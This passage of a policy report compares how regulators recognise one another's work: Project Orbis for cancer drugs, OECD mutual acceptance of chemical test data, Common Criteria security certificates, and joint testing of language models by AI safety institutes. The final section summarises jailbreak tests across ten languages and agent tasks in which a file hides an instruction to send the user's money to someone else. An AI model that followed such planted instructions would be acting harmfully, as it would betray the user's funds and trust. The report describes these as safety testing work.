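The first decisions came in September 2019, when the United States, Australia and Canada approved lenvatinib combined with pembrolizumab for some patients with advanced womb cancer. All three wanted more evidence, so each gave provisional approval under its own rules.

De Claro and colleagues (2020), in *Project Orbis*, counted 60 applications in the first year, covering only 16 projects because each country's application counted separately. They led to 38 approvals, 18 by the FDA and 20 by its partners. The other 22 were not necessarily refused, since a drug submitted in the spring could still be under review in June. Half of the partners received their application within 0.6 months of the FDA, although the longest gap was nine months. The median time to approval was 4.2 months at the FDA and 4.4 months at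 the partners.

Countries did not always finish their reviews at the same time. The FDA approved the breast cancer drug tucatinib in April 2020, followed by Switzerland in May and Canada in June. These gaps are short, and much of the benefit to patients outside the United States probably comes from companies applying in their countries sooner than they otherwise would.

Orbis may also make the partners too dependent on the FDA. The FDA coordinates which drugs enter the scheme, and it often decides before its own deadline. A smaller regulator then has to hurry or explain to patients why Americans already have the drug. It also reads the FDA's opinion before it has finished forming its own. Many early approvals of cancer drugs rest on limited evidence, such as how many tumours shrank, and later trials sometimes fail to show that patients live longer. If the FDA is too optimistic about a drug,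 its partners may repeat the mistake.

The regulators say that each remains fully independent. Partners receive the company's application as well as the FDA's assessment. They can ask their own questions, take longer, approve the drug for fewer patients or refuse it. The tucatinib dates show that they do at least take longer. The similar approval times don't show whether partners judge independently, because four regulators could each review the drug carefully and agree, or three could simply follow the other. A better test would be how often a partner's question changed the FDA's assessment or the conditions of approval.

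## Chemicals: accepting test data but not decisions

Regulators in Project Orbis can read one another's opinions of a drug while still forming their own. Chemicals regulators share something narrower, the results of safety tests, because testing accounts for most of the cost. According to the OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019), a company spends about 21.5 million euros testing one new pesticide ingredient, and a government spends about 170,000 euros reviewing the results. Repeating the tests in a second country would therefore cost more than a hundred times as much as repeating the review.

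Under the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system, a company does each test once and sends the results to every country where it wants to sell. The *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) obliges each member country to accept test data from the others when it assesses a chemical, if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice.

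The decision is legally binding, unlike the arrangements behind MDEP and Orbis, but each government still decides for itself whether anyone may sell the chemical. It also chooses which tests to require, such as a test of what a pesticide does to earthworms.

The system also avoids much of the trouble over trade secrets that reactor and medicines regulators had, because the company gives its study directly to each regulator and the regulators don't need permission to share it with each other.

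OECD countries began working on individual substances, such as mercury, in 1971, and in 1973 they agreed to restrict PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. But thousands of new products were reaching the market every year. By the mid-1970s the governments had concluded that they needed common ways of testing new chemicals before anyone sold them, according to the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*.

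### Test methods and laboratory records

The test guidelines are more than 160 written methods for assessing a chemical's physical properties, its effects on people and wildlife, how it breaks down, and the residues pesticides leave. Often one government proposes a guideline based on its own national method. Experts from other governments, industry, universities and animal welfare groups comment on it, and the member countries must then reach a consensus. Most countries copy the guidelines into their own rules with few or no changes.

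Good laboratory practice concerns how a laboratory organizes and records its work, whichever test it is doing. The rules grew out of a 1970s scandal in which American investigators found that Industrial Bio-Test, one of the largest private testing laboratories, had doctored data. *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* (Myers, vom Saal and colleagues, 2008) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency told 235 chemical companies to re-examine more than 4,000 of the laboratory's tests. The scandal cast doubt on 15% of the pesticides approved in the United States, and three men from the laboratory were sentenced to prison. The FDA issued its first rules on good laboratory practice in 1978, and the OECD adopted its own principles in 1981.

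Under the OECD's principles, one scientist, the study director, signs a written plan before the study starts and takes responsibility for the final report. Staff must record each observation promptly, then sign and date it. If they correct an entry, the original must stay readable. Someone not involved in the study inspects the work and checks that the report matches the raw data. The laboratory then archives the plan, data, report and samples. Inventing a result would therefore require forging many records that agree with one another.

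### Inspecting the laboratories and the inspectors

A regulator in Canada can't easily check the records of a laboratory in South Korea. A second OECD act, from 1989, therefore requires each country to run a programme that monitors its own laboratories. *GLP Compliance Monitoring Programme* (2023), from the Swiss notification authority for chemicals, describes how Switzerland does this with periodic inspections and audits of individual studies. A country with good reason to doubt a foreign laboratory can request information about it from its government.

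A team of inspectors from other countries also checks each national programme every ten years, and the OECD's working party on good laboratory practice discusses the team's findings and agrees on recommendations. The OECD's *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring* lists seven visits in 2022, including those to South Korea, Norway, India and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Ten years is a long interval, roughly twice what the US and the EU set for medicines inspectorates. The pandemic lengthened some gaps further, because the OECD postponed every visit planned for 2020 and 2021.

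The visits matter because other countries don't have to accept data from a country that has not passed an evaluation, according to the OECD's *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes*. Companies can also tell the OECD if a country rejects a study that it should have accepted.

Countries outside the OECD have been able to join since 1997 if they pass the same evaluation. A newcomer starts as a provisional member and must accept data from countries that have already passed. Those countries do not have to accept its data until its own inspectors pass the evaluation. Seven countries have completed the process: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and, since September 2020, Thailand. None of them had to join the OECD, which had 38 members. China, Indonesia and Russia, whose chemical industries the OECD describes as developing, are not among the seven.

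### One rat study and two conclusions

Food companies use titanium dioxide, a white powder, to whiten sweets, sauces and other products. In 2016 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) found no cause for concern about it but wanted better data on its effects on reproduction. A group of companies commissioned a study of rats and their offspring under OECD guideline 443.

The laboratory mixed titanium dioxide into the rats' food at three doses, up to 1,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. Each dose group began with 24 males and 24 females, and the control group was the same size. The laboratory examined fertility, hormones, growth and the nervous system. At EFSA's suggestion, it also checked the colon for clusters of abnormal glands that can precede cancer. The researchers found no harm at any dose.

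*Safety assessment of titanium dioxide (E171) as a food additive* (Younes, Aquilina and colleagues, 2021) describes how EFSA's experts closely reviewed the study. They noted that the laboratory had left out some sperm measurements and had used the wrong sign of puberty in males, and they found the immune tests too flawed to support a conclusion. But they agreed that the powder had not affected fertility or development.

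The panel still concluded that titanium dioxide could "no longer be considered as safe" in food. Other experiments suggested that its particles could break DNA strands and damage chromosomes, and the panel could not rule this out for the food additive. It was also unsure how many of the smallest particles had entered the rats' bodies. In January 2022 the EU published a regulation removing titanium dioxide from its list of permitted food additives.

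Canada used the rat study too. The Government of Canada's *Assessment* takes 1,000 milligrams per kilogram, the highest dose in the study, as a level at which no harm appeared. In June 2022 Health Canada, the country's health department, found no conclusive evidence that the additive was a concern for human health. Its *Titanium dioxide (TiO2) as a food additive* explains that it gave most weight to studies in which animals ate food-grade titanium dioxide in their diet, as people do. Many of the experiments that had raised concern used other forms of the substance, or first broke it into smaller particles than food normally contains.

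Canada considered newer research that EFSA had not. But the two regulators agreed on most of what the rat study showed. They disagreed about which other experiments were relevant and how to act on uncertainty that nobody could eliminate. The *Review of titanium dioxide as a food additive* by FSANZ, the food regulator for Australia and New Zealand, reports that a British expert committee also thought the evidence did not support EFSA's conclusions.

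If the laboratory also followed good laboratory practice, no member country could have required the study to be repeated just because it was foreign. Avoiding the repeat would have saved money and spared animals without committing any country to a view on titanium dioxide. Under mutual recognition of approvals, the EU would have had to keep allowing an additive it no longer considered safe, unless the agreement made an exception.

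### What 309 million euros a year consists of

The OECD's savings estimate covers its whole chemicals programme, including some work on computer predictions and common document formats. It is based on data from 2016 to 2018.

| Source of saving or cost | Million euros a year |
|---|---|
| Tests of new pesticides not repeated | 206.9 |
| Tests of new biocides, such as disinfectants, not repeated | 61.3 |
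| Tests of new industrial chemicals not repeated or replaced by predictions | 44.7 |
| Tests of existing industrial chemicals not repeated or replaced by predictions | 0.8 |
| Common format for governments' pesticide reviews | 2.2 |
| Common format for companies' pesticide applications | 2.0 |
| Cost of running and attending the programme | −8.4 |
| Net saving | 309.5 |

The pesticide figure is based on the roughly 11 new pesticides that reach the market each year. Testing each one once costs 21.5 million euros, or 236.5 million euros for all 11. The OECD assumes that companies sell each pesticide in 3.5 regions on average and that, without the system, each region after the first would reject 35% of the test data because its methods differed. Companies would then spend an extra 2.5 × 35% × 236.5 million, or about 207 million euros a year, on repeating tests.

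The 35% rejection rate cannot be observed, because it comes from a survey of companies about what would happen without the system. The estimated saving is proportional to this rate. If regulators would have rejected only 10% of the data, the saving on pesticides would be about 59 million euros, and the system would still save several times what it costs. The OECD considers its assumption conservative, because countries would be unlikely to accept 65% of the results from methods that differed from their own. That seems reasonable, and the estimate also leaves out medicines and the cost of delays. Still, the total is best read as an order of magnitude.

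The OECD estimates that its programme also spares about 32,700 animals a year in tests of new industrial chemicals alone. It attributes roughly 22,800 of these to countries accepting each other's test data and the rest to computer predictions.

Less than 1% of the savings come from governments doing less review work, but governments can save more by relying on each other's reviews. Officials told the OECD that reviewing a new pesticide takes 1.95 person-years, and that starting from another country's report in the common format saves 1.02 of them. The 1981 decision does not require this reliance, but it is much easier when both regulators are looking at the same tests.

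### Waiting for a guideline

Consensus takes time. The OECD has added to or revised the guidelines almost every year, but it admits it has already dealt with many of the easy subjects. It expects agreement to become slower as the science gets harder and more countries take part. Even guidance on ordinary technology can take years. In 2020 the working party on good laboratory practice set up a group to consider new technologies, including cloud computing, and it planned to publish its guidance on cloud computing in the third quarter of 2023.

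Data from a new kind of test are harder to get accepted abroad, because the duty to accept data applies only to methods with an OECD guideline. Suppose a laboratory develops a test on human cells that predicts harm better than the usual test on rats. A foreign regulator may accept the result but doesn't have to. A company that wants to be sure of selling everywhere will keep using rats until the OECD has agreed on a guideline for the cell test.

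The OECD is working on such methods and adapting its guidelines to nanomaterials, whose tiny particles can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance. That work matters in cases like titanium dioxide, where the rat study answered the questions in its guideline fairly well but EFSA still had doubts, mainly about nanoparticles and DNA.

### Good records of a poor test

Myers and colleagues used bisphenol A, a chemical that mimics the hormone oestrogen, to argue that a laboratory can follow every rule and still miss harm. In 2008 the FDA and EFSA considered it safe at the levels people were exposed to. Both agencies relied mainly on a few industry-funded studies that followed good laboratory practice, and gave much less weight to hundreds of academic studies, many of which had found harm at low doses.

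Myers and colleagues argued that good laboratory practice guarantees honest records but does not ensure that an experiment is well designed. The rules do not require a sensitive test, an up-to-date method or independent replication. One of the studies used a strain of rat that responds to a synthetic oestrogen only at more than 100 times the dose in a contraceptive pill. That strain is unlikely to show the effects of a weaker substance at low doses. Two other studies included a positive control, a drug known to cause the effects in question, to check that the experiments could detect them. The drug had no effect on any outcome, which suggests that the experiments had failed. An expert panel of the US National Toxicology Program rejected both studies as unusable, but the FDA continued to treat them as reliable.

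Rochelle Tyl, who had directed some of the criticized studies, replied the next year in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (Tyl 2009). She objected that the critics had ignored the different roles of exploratory research and studies that follow a guideline, and described how regulators develop guidelines and validate new measurements before adding them. There is a good case for this division of labour. Academic laboratories can look for unexpected effects with whatever method suits them, but a regulator deciding whether to ban a product needs a method that other laboratories can repeat and that a company can't adjust to get the answer it wants.

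This defence works better for guidelines in general than for a particular study that used an insensitive animal. *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices* (vom Saal and Myers, 2010) returned to Tyl's measurements of the prostate in mice. The critics had earlier pointed out that the glands of her untreated mice weighed over 70% more than other laboratories had found, and suspected that her staff had weighed surrounding tissue too. They also pointed out that more than 200 government-funded animal studies had reported effects at low doses, whereas no industry-funded study had. The critics had a stake in the argument, since the agencies were setting aside academic research like theirs. But they did not want to abolish the rules, and in *Good Laboratory Practices* (2009), Myers, vom Saal and colleagues wrote that they did not object to the original purpose of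 reducing fraud.

The OECD's decision requires countries to accept studies that follow its rules, but not to find them convincing or to ignore all others. *Biomonitoring Studies Should Be Used by Regulatory Agencies* describes how several expert panels reviewed largely the same research on bisphenol A within a short period and reached different conclusions. EFSA and the FDA had promised to consider all the available data, but their own guidelines, not the OECD's decision, limited them to a few studies that followed good laboratory practice, and they left out nearly 1,000 others.

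## IT security: certificates recognised up to a limit

Chemicals regulators accept one another's test results but draw their own conclusions. In IT security, governments also accept one another's conclusions, as long as the evaluation did not go very deep. They use a common international standard, the Common Criteria, to evaluate the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and passport chips.

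Participants in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) recognise certificates issued by other participants. The Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events* records that the arrangement reached 36 participants when Cyprus joined in August 2025. Some participants issue certificates, through 18 schemes as of March 2023, while the rest only accept them.

### Vendor, laboratory and certification body

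Suppose a company wants to sell a router to governments. It writes a security target, a document that lists the router's security functions and specifies which parts of the product the evaluation will cover. It then chooses and pays a licensed laboratory. The laboratory sets up the router by following the company's manual, tests it, looks for weaknesses and writes a detailed technical report. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

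Patel (2026) did these evaluations at an American commercial laboratory and describes them in *SoK*. For example, a security target may list twelve combinations of encryption methods, but the evaluator connects to the device and finds nine. A router may silently accept an outdated protocol that it is supposed to reject. Devices also sometimes lose settings when they restart, so the evaluator changes a setting, restarts the device and checks whether the change was kept.

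An evaluation takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The public can read the security target and a short certification report but not the laboratory's technical report, so a foreign government relies mostly on a summary.

The certificate covers only what the company chose to include. The company can leave out a popular feature, or assume that another system will check users' passwords. Each omission may be reasonable, but a buyer who sees only the word "certified" won't know about them.

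### Seven levels and the 2014 limit

The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, which measure how closely the laboratory examined the product. A higher level doesn't necessarily mean a more secure product. ISO, the international standards organization, labels EAL1 "functionally tested" and EAL2 "structurally tested". From EAL4 up, the laboratory also examines source code, and the highest levels require formal, mathematical methods. A plus sign, as in EAL4+, means the company added requirements from outside the level.

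The first version of the CCRA, from May 2000, covered evaluations up to EAL4. Governments replaced it with a narrower one, which took effect on 8 September 2014, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, the German agency for IT security. The new arrangement covers evaluations up to EAL2 and evaluations that strictly follow jointly written requirements for a type of product. It also covers the company's process for fixing flaws and the written requirements themselves.

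A separate agreement among a group of European countries, SOG-IS, went further. Its members typically recognized evaluations up to EAL4, according to CyberCercle (2026), a French forum on digital security. They recognized higher levels only in two "technical domains", one for smart cards and similar devices and one for hardware with a protective casing, such as payment terminals. For evaluations that did not use jointly written requirements, the limits were as follows.

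| Depth of the evaluation | How CCRA members treat it | How SOG-IS members treated it |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 or EAL2 | Recognize it in full | Recognized it in full |
| EAL3 or EAL4 | Recognize it only up to EAL2 | Recognized it in full |
| EAL5 to EAL7, in a technical domain | Recognize it only up to EAL2 | Recognized it in full, if the certification body was qualified for that domain |
| EAL5 to EAL7, other products | Recognize it only up to EAL2 | Typically recognized it only up to EAL4 |

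The limit affects many products. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022) counted 1,619 products with current certificates in December 2021, and EAL4+ was the most common rating. A CCRA member outside Europe is only required to recognize part of an EAL4+ evaluation, unless the evaluation followed jointly written requirements. The member can still read the certification report and decide how much weight to give the rest, but that would be reliance rather than mutual recognition.

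### Writing the requirements together

A protection profile lists the security requirements for one type of product, such as routers or disk encryption. The CCRA encourages countries to write these profiles together. The profile for routers and similar devices is written by the ND iTC, an international group of companies, government agencies, laboratories and academics. ND iTC's *Supporting Document* (2025), published that November, sets out how laboratories must check each requirement. If laboratories in Canada and Japan follow the same instructions, each country has less reason to doubt the other's results.

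The United States has gone furthest in this direction. Its scheme dropped evaluation assurance levels (EALs), and every product of a given type must now meet the same profile, with nothing added or left out. Products for US national security systems must be certified against profiles the US scheme has published. A company whose product has had an in-depth evaluation in Europe may therefore need another to sell it for use in those systems.

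Writing a profile takes time, but less than one might expect from an international committee. The group for printers and copiers released its first draft for comment in September 2021, the finished profile in October 2022 and version 1.1 in December 2025. Cloud services are harder because they have no fixed version to test. The experts working on them were on the second edition of their guidance by March 2025.

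Uniform tests also miss things. Patel notes that a profile has to suit a whole category of products, so its tests tend to cover what every product can easily do. The evaluator tries each encryption method and each setting separately, but doesn't have to test how they interact. A router is easy to test when the evaluator's computer connects to it, but much harder when the router has to start the connection. The certificate doesn't show which functions were tested more thoroughly.

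### Why deeper evaluations rarely cross borders

A deep evaluation depends heavily on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time. Experts can write down, step by step, how to check a router's encryption, but as Patel points out, they can't do the same for finding an unknown flaw. Two laboratories that are equally good at the scripted tests may differ greatly at finding unknown flaws.

European governments openly treated certification bodies as unequal. When their agreement took effect, members recognized only the German, French, British and Dutch bodies for smart cards, according to BSI's *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates*. A laboratory needs expensive equipment and years of practice to test a chip by attacking it, and a country without a chip industry has little reason to pay for either.

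Access to source code is another obstacle. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) requires companies to give source code to the laboratory where necessary, with safeguards against disclosure. A company may trust one laboratory with its code but not laboratories in ten countries. The other nine governments then have to accept a conclusion about code they have never seen. An AI safety institute would be in a similar position if only its partner had access to an unreleased model.

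Laboratories also have to keep some of their attack methods secret, because criminals would pay to learn, for example, how to extract the key from a bank card. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists the ability to protect confidential and sensitive information among the conditions for laboratories that work at the EU's higher level. If a laboratory shares its methods with 36 governments, the methods may well leak, but most of those governments can't tell whether it tried the right attacks unless they see them.

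Many of these products protect a government's own secrets. If a foreign laboratory finds a subtle weakness, its government might keep it quiet and use it for spying. A domestic certification body removes that worry. Under the earlier recognition arrangement, available on the Common Criteria Portal, participants "should" recognize one another's certificates, but could decline in an individual case because of national law or an official obligation.

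### Checking the certification bodies

Countries that issue certificates assess one another before and after they join. *302 CCRA-certificate approval* (2025), from the Swedish certification body CSEC, describes both steps. A new issuing country undergoes a "shadow certification", in which a team from other members examines at least two of its certifications on site. Periodic assessments follow, which may include interviews with the country's certifiers and visits to their offices.

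These visits test whether a certification body is competent, as the audits of medicines inspectorates did for the FDA. But the FDA could recognize Slovakia's inspectorate for just one kind of factory, while the CCRA sets the same limit on evaluation depth for every country. Even a country with excellent laboratories gets no automatic recognition for evaluations that go beyond that limit.

Issuing certificates takes resources, and two countries have stopped doing it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre announced in October 2019 that it had stopped. It considered evaluations of individual products less and less relevant to overall security, and British companies and buyers had shown little demand for them. New Zealand, which had shared a scheme with Australia, stopped issuing certificates in October 2021 because it was contributing relatively little effort. Both countries still accept certificates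 from the other participating countries.

A country that accepts certificates without issuing them gets most of the benefit at little cost. A certificate that counts in 36 countries replaces fewer than 35 further evaluations, because many of those countries have no scheme that could have done one. This makes the savings hard to estimate. If an evaluation costs $300,000 and a company would otherwise have needed one in each of five countries, recognition saves it $1.2 million. Issuing countries certified 367 products in 2020, but it is unclear from that figure how many would otherwise have needed even a second evaluation.

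### The EU's own scheme

The EU has replaced its members' national schemes with a common one, the EUCC, which has issued certificates since February 2025. The EUCC has a much firmer legal basis than the CCRA because it rests on a regulation that binds every member state. Its two levels, "substantial" and "high", depend on how capable an attacker the laboratory had to consider. Companies may not assess their own products at either.

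The EU still limits depth, but the limit applies to issuing certificates rather than to recognizing them. The two most demanding grades of vulnerability analysis are normally available only in the two technical domains that SOG-IS used, or for product types with an approved profile. Laboratories and certification bodies also need special authorization to work at the "high" level. The EU thus tries to ensure that a deep evaluation is good enough before anyone has to recognize it.

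The scheme also reduces repeated work on products with certified components. A bank card, for example, combines a chip from one company with software from another. If the chip already has a certificate, the laboratory evaluating the card can build on that result. Common rules require the chip's laboratory to share the information relevant to the card's evaluation, including details that the public reports leave out.

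The new scheme did not fit well with the CCRA, which requires governments to issue certificates or supervise the bodies that do. According to CSEC, national certification bodies in the EU could not issue new certificates under their old schemes after 27 February 2026, and private bodies were to take over. Eurosmart (2023), a trade association for the digital security industry, had warned that companies might lose international recognition and asked governments to uphold the CCRA until the EU had an equivalent agreement.

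In March 2025, CCRA members agreed that a private body can put the CCRA mark on an EU certificate if its government has licensed it and also checks that certificate. In Sweden, CSEC reviews the security target, the laboratory's technical report and the draft certificate. If it finds a problem, it refuses the mark, but the EU certificate stays valid. A product can therefore hold a certificate that is recognised throughout the EU but not in the United States or Japan.

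ENISA says recognition continues as before when a public body that belongs to the CCRA issues the EU certificate. European members of the CCRA still recognize certificates from outside the EU. But ENISA calls the arrangement a short-term solution and says the two systems have not yet established full mutual recognition. The extra government check brings back some of the review that recognition is supposed to remove, although the check is much smaller than a second evaluation.

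### A certificate for last year's software

A certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. Under the EU regulation, a company that advertises a product as certified must sell one that is "strictly identical" to the version evaluated. But companies constantly change their software, often to fix security holes. Customers must then choose between installing the patch, which means running a version that wasn't certified, and keeping the certified version with a known security hole.

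Since June 2019, the CCRA has moved certificates to an archive once they are five years old, though some countries allow less time. sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a searchable database of certificates, lists two certificates dated 1 June 2026. The French one, for identity software on a chip, lasts until June 2031, and the American one, for Juniper network software, lasts until June 2028. If a company patches its product every month, the certified version will be 24 updates behind the current one after two years and 60 behind after five.

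In *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), the EU tried to clarify how updates affect a product's certificate. A change is minor if it doesn't reduce the assurance that the certificate gives. The certification body then writes a short maintenance report and leaves the certificate in place. A change that may reduce the assurance is major and requires a new evaluation of the product. The regulation gives fixing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change, so the most urgent patches may have to go through the slower procedure.

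A technical reason for this is that a hurried fix to a security function can easily break something else, and the laboratory has never seen the new code. But attackers can exploit the unpatched flaw while the laboratory checks the fix. The EU scheme also lets a company have its patching procedure assessed during the original evaluation, which should help if the certification body then trusts that procedure. Eurosmart (2025) had asked for clearer rules on when a patch needs a new certificate. The amendment defines the two kinds of change, but certification bodies still have to classify each change.

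Authorities can at least warn users about vulnerabilities. In July 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page carried a bulletin about a vulnerability in certain Cisco routers, naming the exact software versions. A certificate can also go out of date because administrators change the settings, and warnings don't help with that. For example, someone may turn on an old encryption method for one customer and forget to turn it off. The router is then no longer in the configuration that the laboratory tested, and no one is responsible for detecting the change.

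### Paperwork and real flaws

Critics have long complained that certification rewards good documents more than secure products. The company seeking certification pays the laboratory and can switch to another, so a laboratory that asks awkward questions may lose business. Much of the work concerns documents. Companies copy security targets from older products, and laboratories send descriptions back until the descriptions meet the standard's requirements. In one well-known failure, researchers defeated a certified device for entering card PINs by cutting a small hole in its case and attaching a paperclip to a wire inside.

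Deep evaluations have also missed vulnerabilities. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) point to three, ROCA, Minerva and TPM-Fail, that let attackers recover private keys from products with high assurance levels. When a card's evaluation builds on the chip's, a mistake about the chip carries over to the card. The records did not show clearly how one product depended on another, so it was hard to work out which certified products each flaw affected.

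Defenders can answer that people expect too much of a certificate. When a laboratory evaluates a product against a profile, it usually starts its search for vulnerabilities from public sources and assumes an attacker with limited time and ordinary equipment. Patel, a frequent critic of the system, thinks this is still useful. It catches simple mistakes, and it catches known flaws in old software components if the company has told the laboratory which components it used. The scripted tests also catch products that don't do what their makers claim.

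That defence works for an ordinary router but not for ROCA. The laboratories that evaluated those chips were supposed to consider highly capable attackers, and researchers still found a new way in. Patel's evidence is also limited, since it comes partly from one person's work at one laboratory from 2019 to 2021 and doesn't show how often each problem occurs.

A few famous failures can't show whether certification works overall, because uncertified products might have had more flaws. Janovsky and colleagues did a broader analysis, using software to match certificates with a public vulnerability database. They found that some security requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This suggests that the content of an evaluation matters, although companies that take on stricter requirements may already be more careful.

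France and Germany have also tried a shorter evaluation that gives the laboratory a fixed amount of time. They recognize each other's certificates under an agreement published by ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. A time limit leaves less room for long exchanges about documents, but it makes the result depend even more on the evaluator's skill. The agreement therefore commits the participants to maintaining trust in each other's "technical judgement and competence".

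## AI models: the joint tests of the safety institutes

Test results for AI models also depend on the evaluator's skill and choices. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on the same model and at first got different scores. Members of the Network have since run two larger joint exercises and written guidance on testing.

The institutes joined the tests voluntarily, without a treaty, to learn how to test models together. Unlike the regulators of reactors and medicines, they had no approval to grant. Most of the models were open, meaning that anyone can download and run them, so the institutes could usually work without a developer's permission and show one another everything they found.

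### The same model, three scores

The pilot exercise took place in October and November 2024. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the three institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from the American company Meta, on public benchmarks. Members knew that some of these benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, but they wanted to study the testing process rather than the model. Their experts met weekly and recorded the settings they used.

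One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school math word problems. All three institutes showed the model eight solved examples and had it reason step by step before answering. Singapore and the US used the same eight examples. The model still scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's.

To find out why, the institutes exchanged code and output logs and reviewed the transcripts together. They found two technical causes, output parsing and the token limit.

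Parsing is how the marking program finds the answer in the model's text. Suppose the right answer is 18 and the model ends with "So 18 of the 24 apples are left." A program that takes the last number will read 24 and mark the answer wrong. The token limit is the most the model may write (a token is a word or part of a word). If the model reaches the limit before giving an answer, the program marks the response wrong too.

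Once the institutes had aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, though the model was no better at mathematics than before. The benchmark's usual test set has 1,319 problems, so the correction would have added about 83 correct answers on the full set.

| Institute | Mathematics, % correct | Reading, F1 score | How it prompted the model for reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (first 89.9) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
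| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

The reading scores come from SQuAD2.0, in which the model reads a passage and answers a question about it. Some questions have no answer in the passage, and the model should recognize this instead of inventing one. The F1 score gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the right answer is "Isaac Newton" and the model writes "Sir Isaac Newton", two of its three words are correct (a precision of 2/3) and it includes both required words (a recall of 1). The F1 score combines the two as 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8. A correct answer given in a long sentence scores much lower, so it helps to tell the model exactly what form the answer should take.

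This time the institutes prompted the model differently on purpose. Singapore's method differed from the UK's mainly in its four examples, which may explain most of the 4.2-point gap between them. The US had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, so it is unclear how much each contributed to its 9.4-point lead over the UK.

The disagreement about mathematics came from a technical problem that the institutes could fix. The two reading scores were both valid, since 73.3 is a fair estimate of what a casual user would get and 82.7 is closer to what the model can do. The institutes suggested agreeing on methods before testing starts and reporting a range of scores from different prompts.

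The American institute also ran a third benchmark in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the solved examples were all in English, which may have lowered the scores in the other languages. The next exercise therefore made more use of members' native speakers.

### Ten languages and one test operator

The second exercise tested whether models' safeguards work in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that members translated existing English prompts into nine languages, including French, Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili. Some prompts were requests for help with crimes or for private information. Others were jailbreaks, attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

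Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model then classified each response as acceptable or unacceptable, and native speakers at the participating institutes checked the classifications.

The human annotators found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. The models usually did slightly better in English than in other languages, but on privacy questions they did worse in English than in several others. The models did worst on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model responded acceptably only about half the time.

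The AI judge disagreed with the annotators in 18.9% of the Japanese cases and 15% of the Telugu ones. It often gave too much weight to warnings. One prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of hair belonging to a named man. The model explained what the test would need and recommended getting legal advice. The judge rated this answer factual and suitably cautious, but the human annotator thought so much detail encouraged the user to go ahead. Another person might well have agreed with the judge, and annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw a prompt again.

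The law can also change what counts as a good response, so even a perfectly translated prompt may test something different in another country. Canada's institute translated its prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but assessed the responses by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to test malicious use no longer did so under Canadian law.

In the pilot, three institutes each ran the same tests. This time one institute ran the tests and the others each studied one or more languages. This avoided a lot of repetition and covered the ten languages better than any single institute could have. But a mistake in Singapore's set-up would have affected every language, and in the pilot the institutes had discovered the parsing problem because they duplicated the work. Australia and Japan did repeat the tests in Mandarin and Japanese, which provided a partial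 check.

The UK also led a cybersecurity part of the exercise. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the UK ran two benchmarks, including an internal one from France with 13,000 prompts, each attempted ten times. Sharing an internal test goes further than exchanging scores on public ones. Reviewing the results was quicker than in the pilot because members had agreed on prompts and software beforehand.

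### Testing agents

The third exercise, which members published in July 2025, tested AI agents in nine languages. An agent uses tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, to carry out a task in several steps. Singapore led the part of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on cybersecurity. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

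In the first part, each agent faced 156 tasks per language, using simulated tools so that it could do no real damage. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, an innocent user asked the agent to read a file, and the file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to someone else. Still others were innocent but easy to handle badly. For example, the agent had to post tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contained a password.

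The larger of the two models passed about 46% of the tasks on average across the languages, and the smaller one about 23%. The best result in any language was about 57%. These rates are much lower than in the second exercise, but the models and tasks were different, and an agent can fail in more ways than a chatbot. An agent failed an innocent task if it refused to help or couldn't get its tools to work, which happened in about 30% of the innocent tasks in English. A failure therefore doesn't always mean that the agent did something harmful.

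Low ability can also make an agent look safe. The smaller model protected sensitive information 8 percentage points better in Farsi than in English. Canada's institute suspected that the model was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, and expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they improved.

With 156 tasks and a pass rate near 46%, the standard error is about 4 points, so small differences between languages may be due to chance. Some human annotators gave every case a pass or a fail, while others more readily marked a case as impossible to assess, which could change the score. The report also contains two figures for the larger model's pass rate in English, 57.1% in Canada's chapter and 60% in France's.

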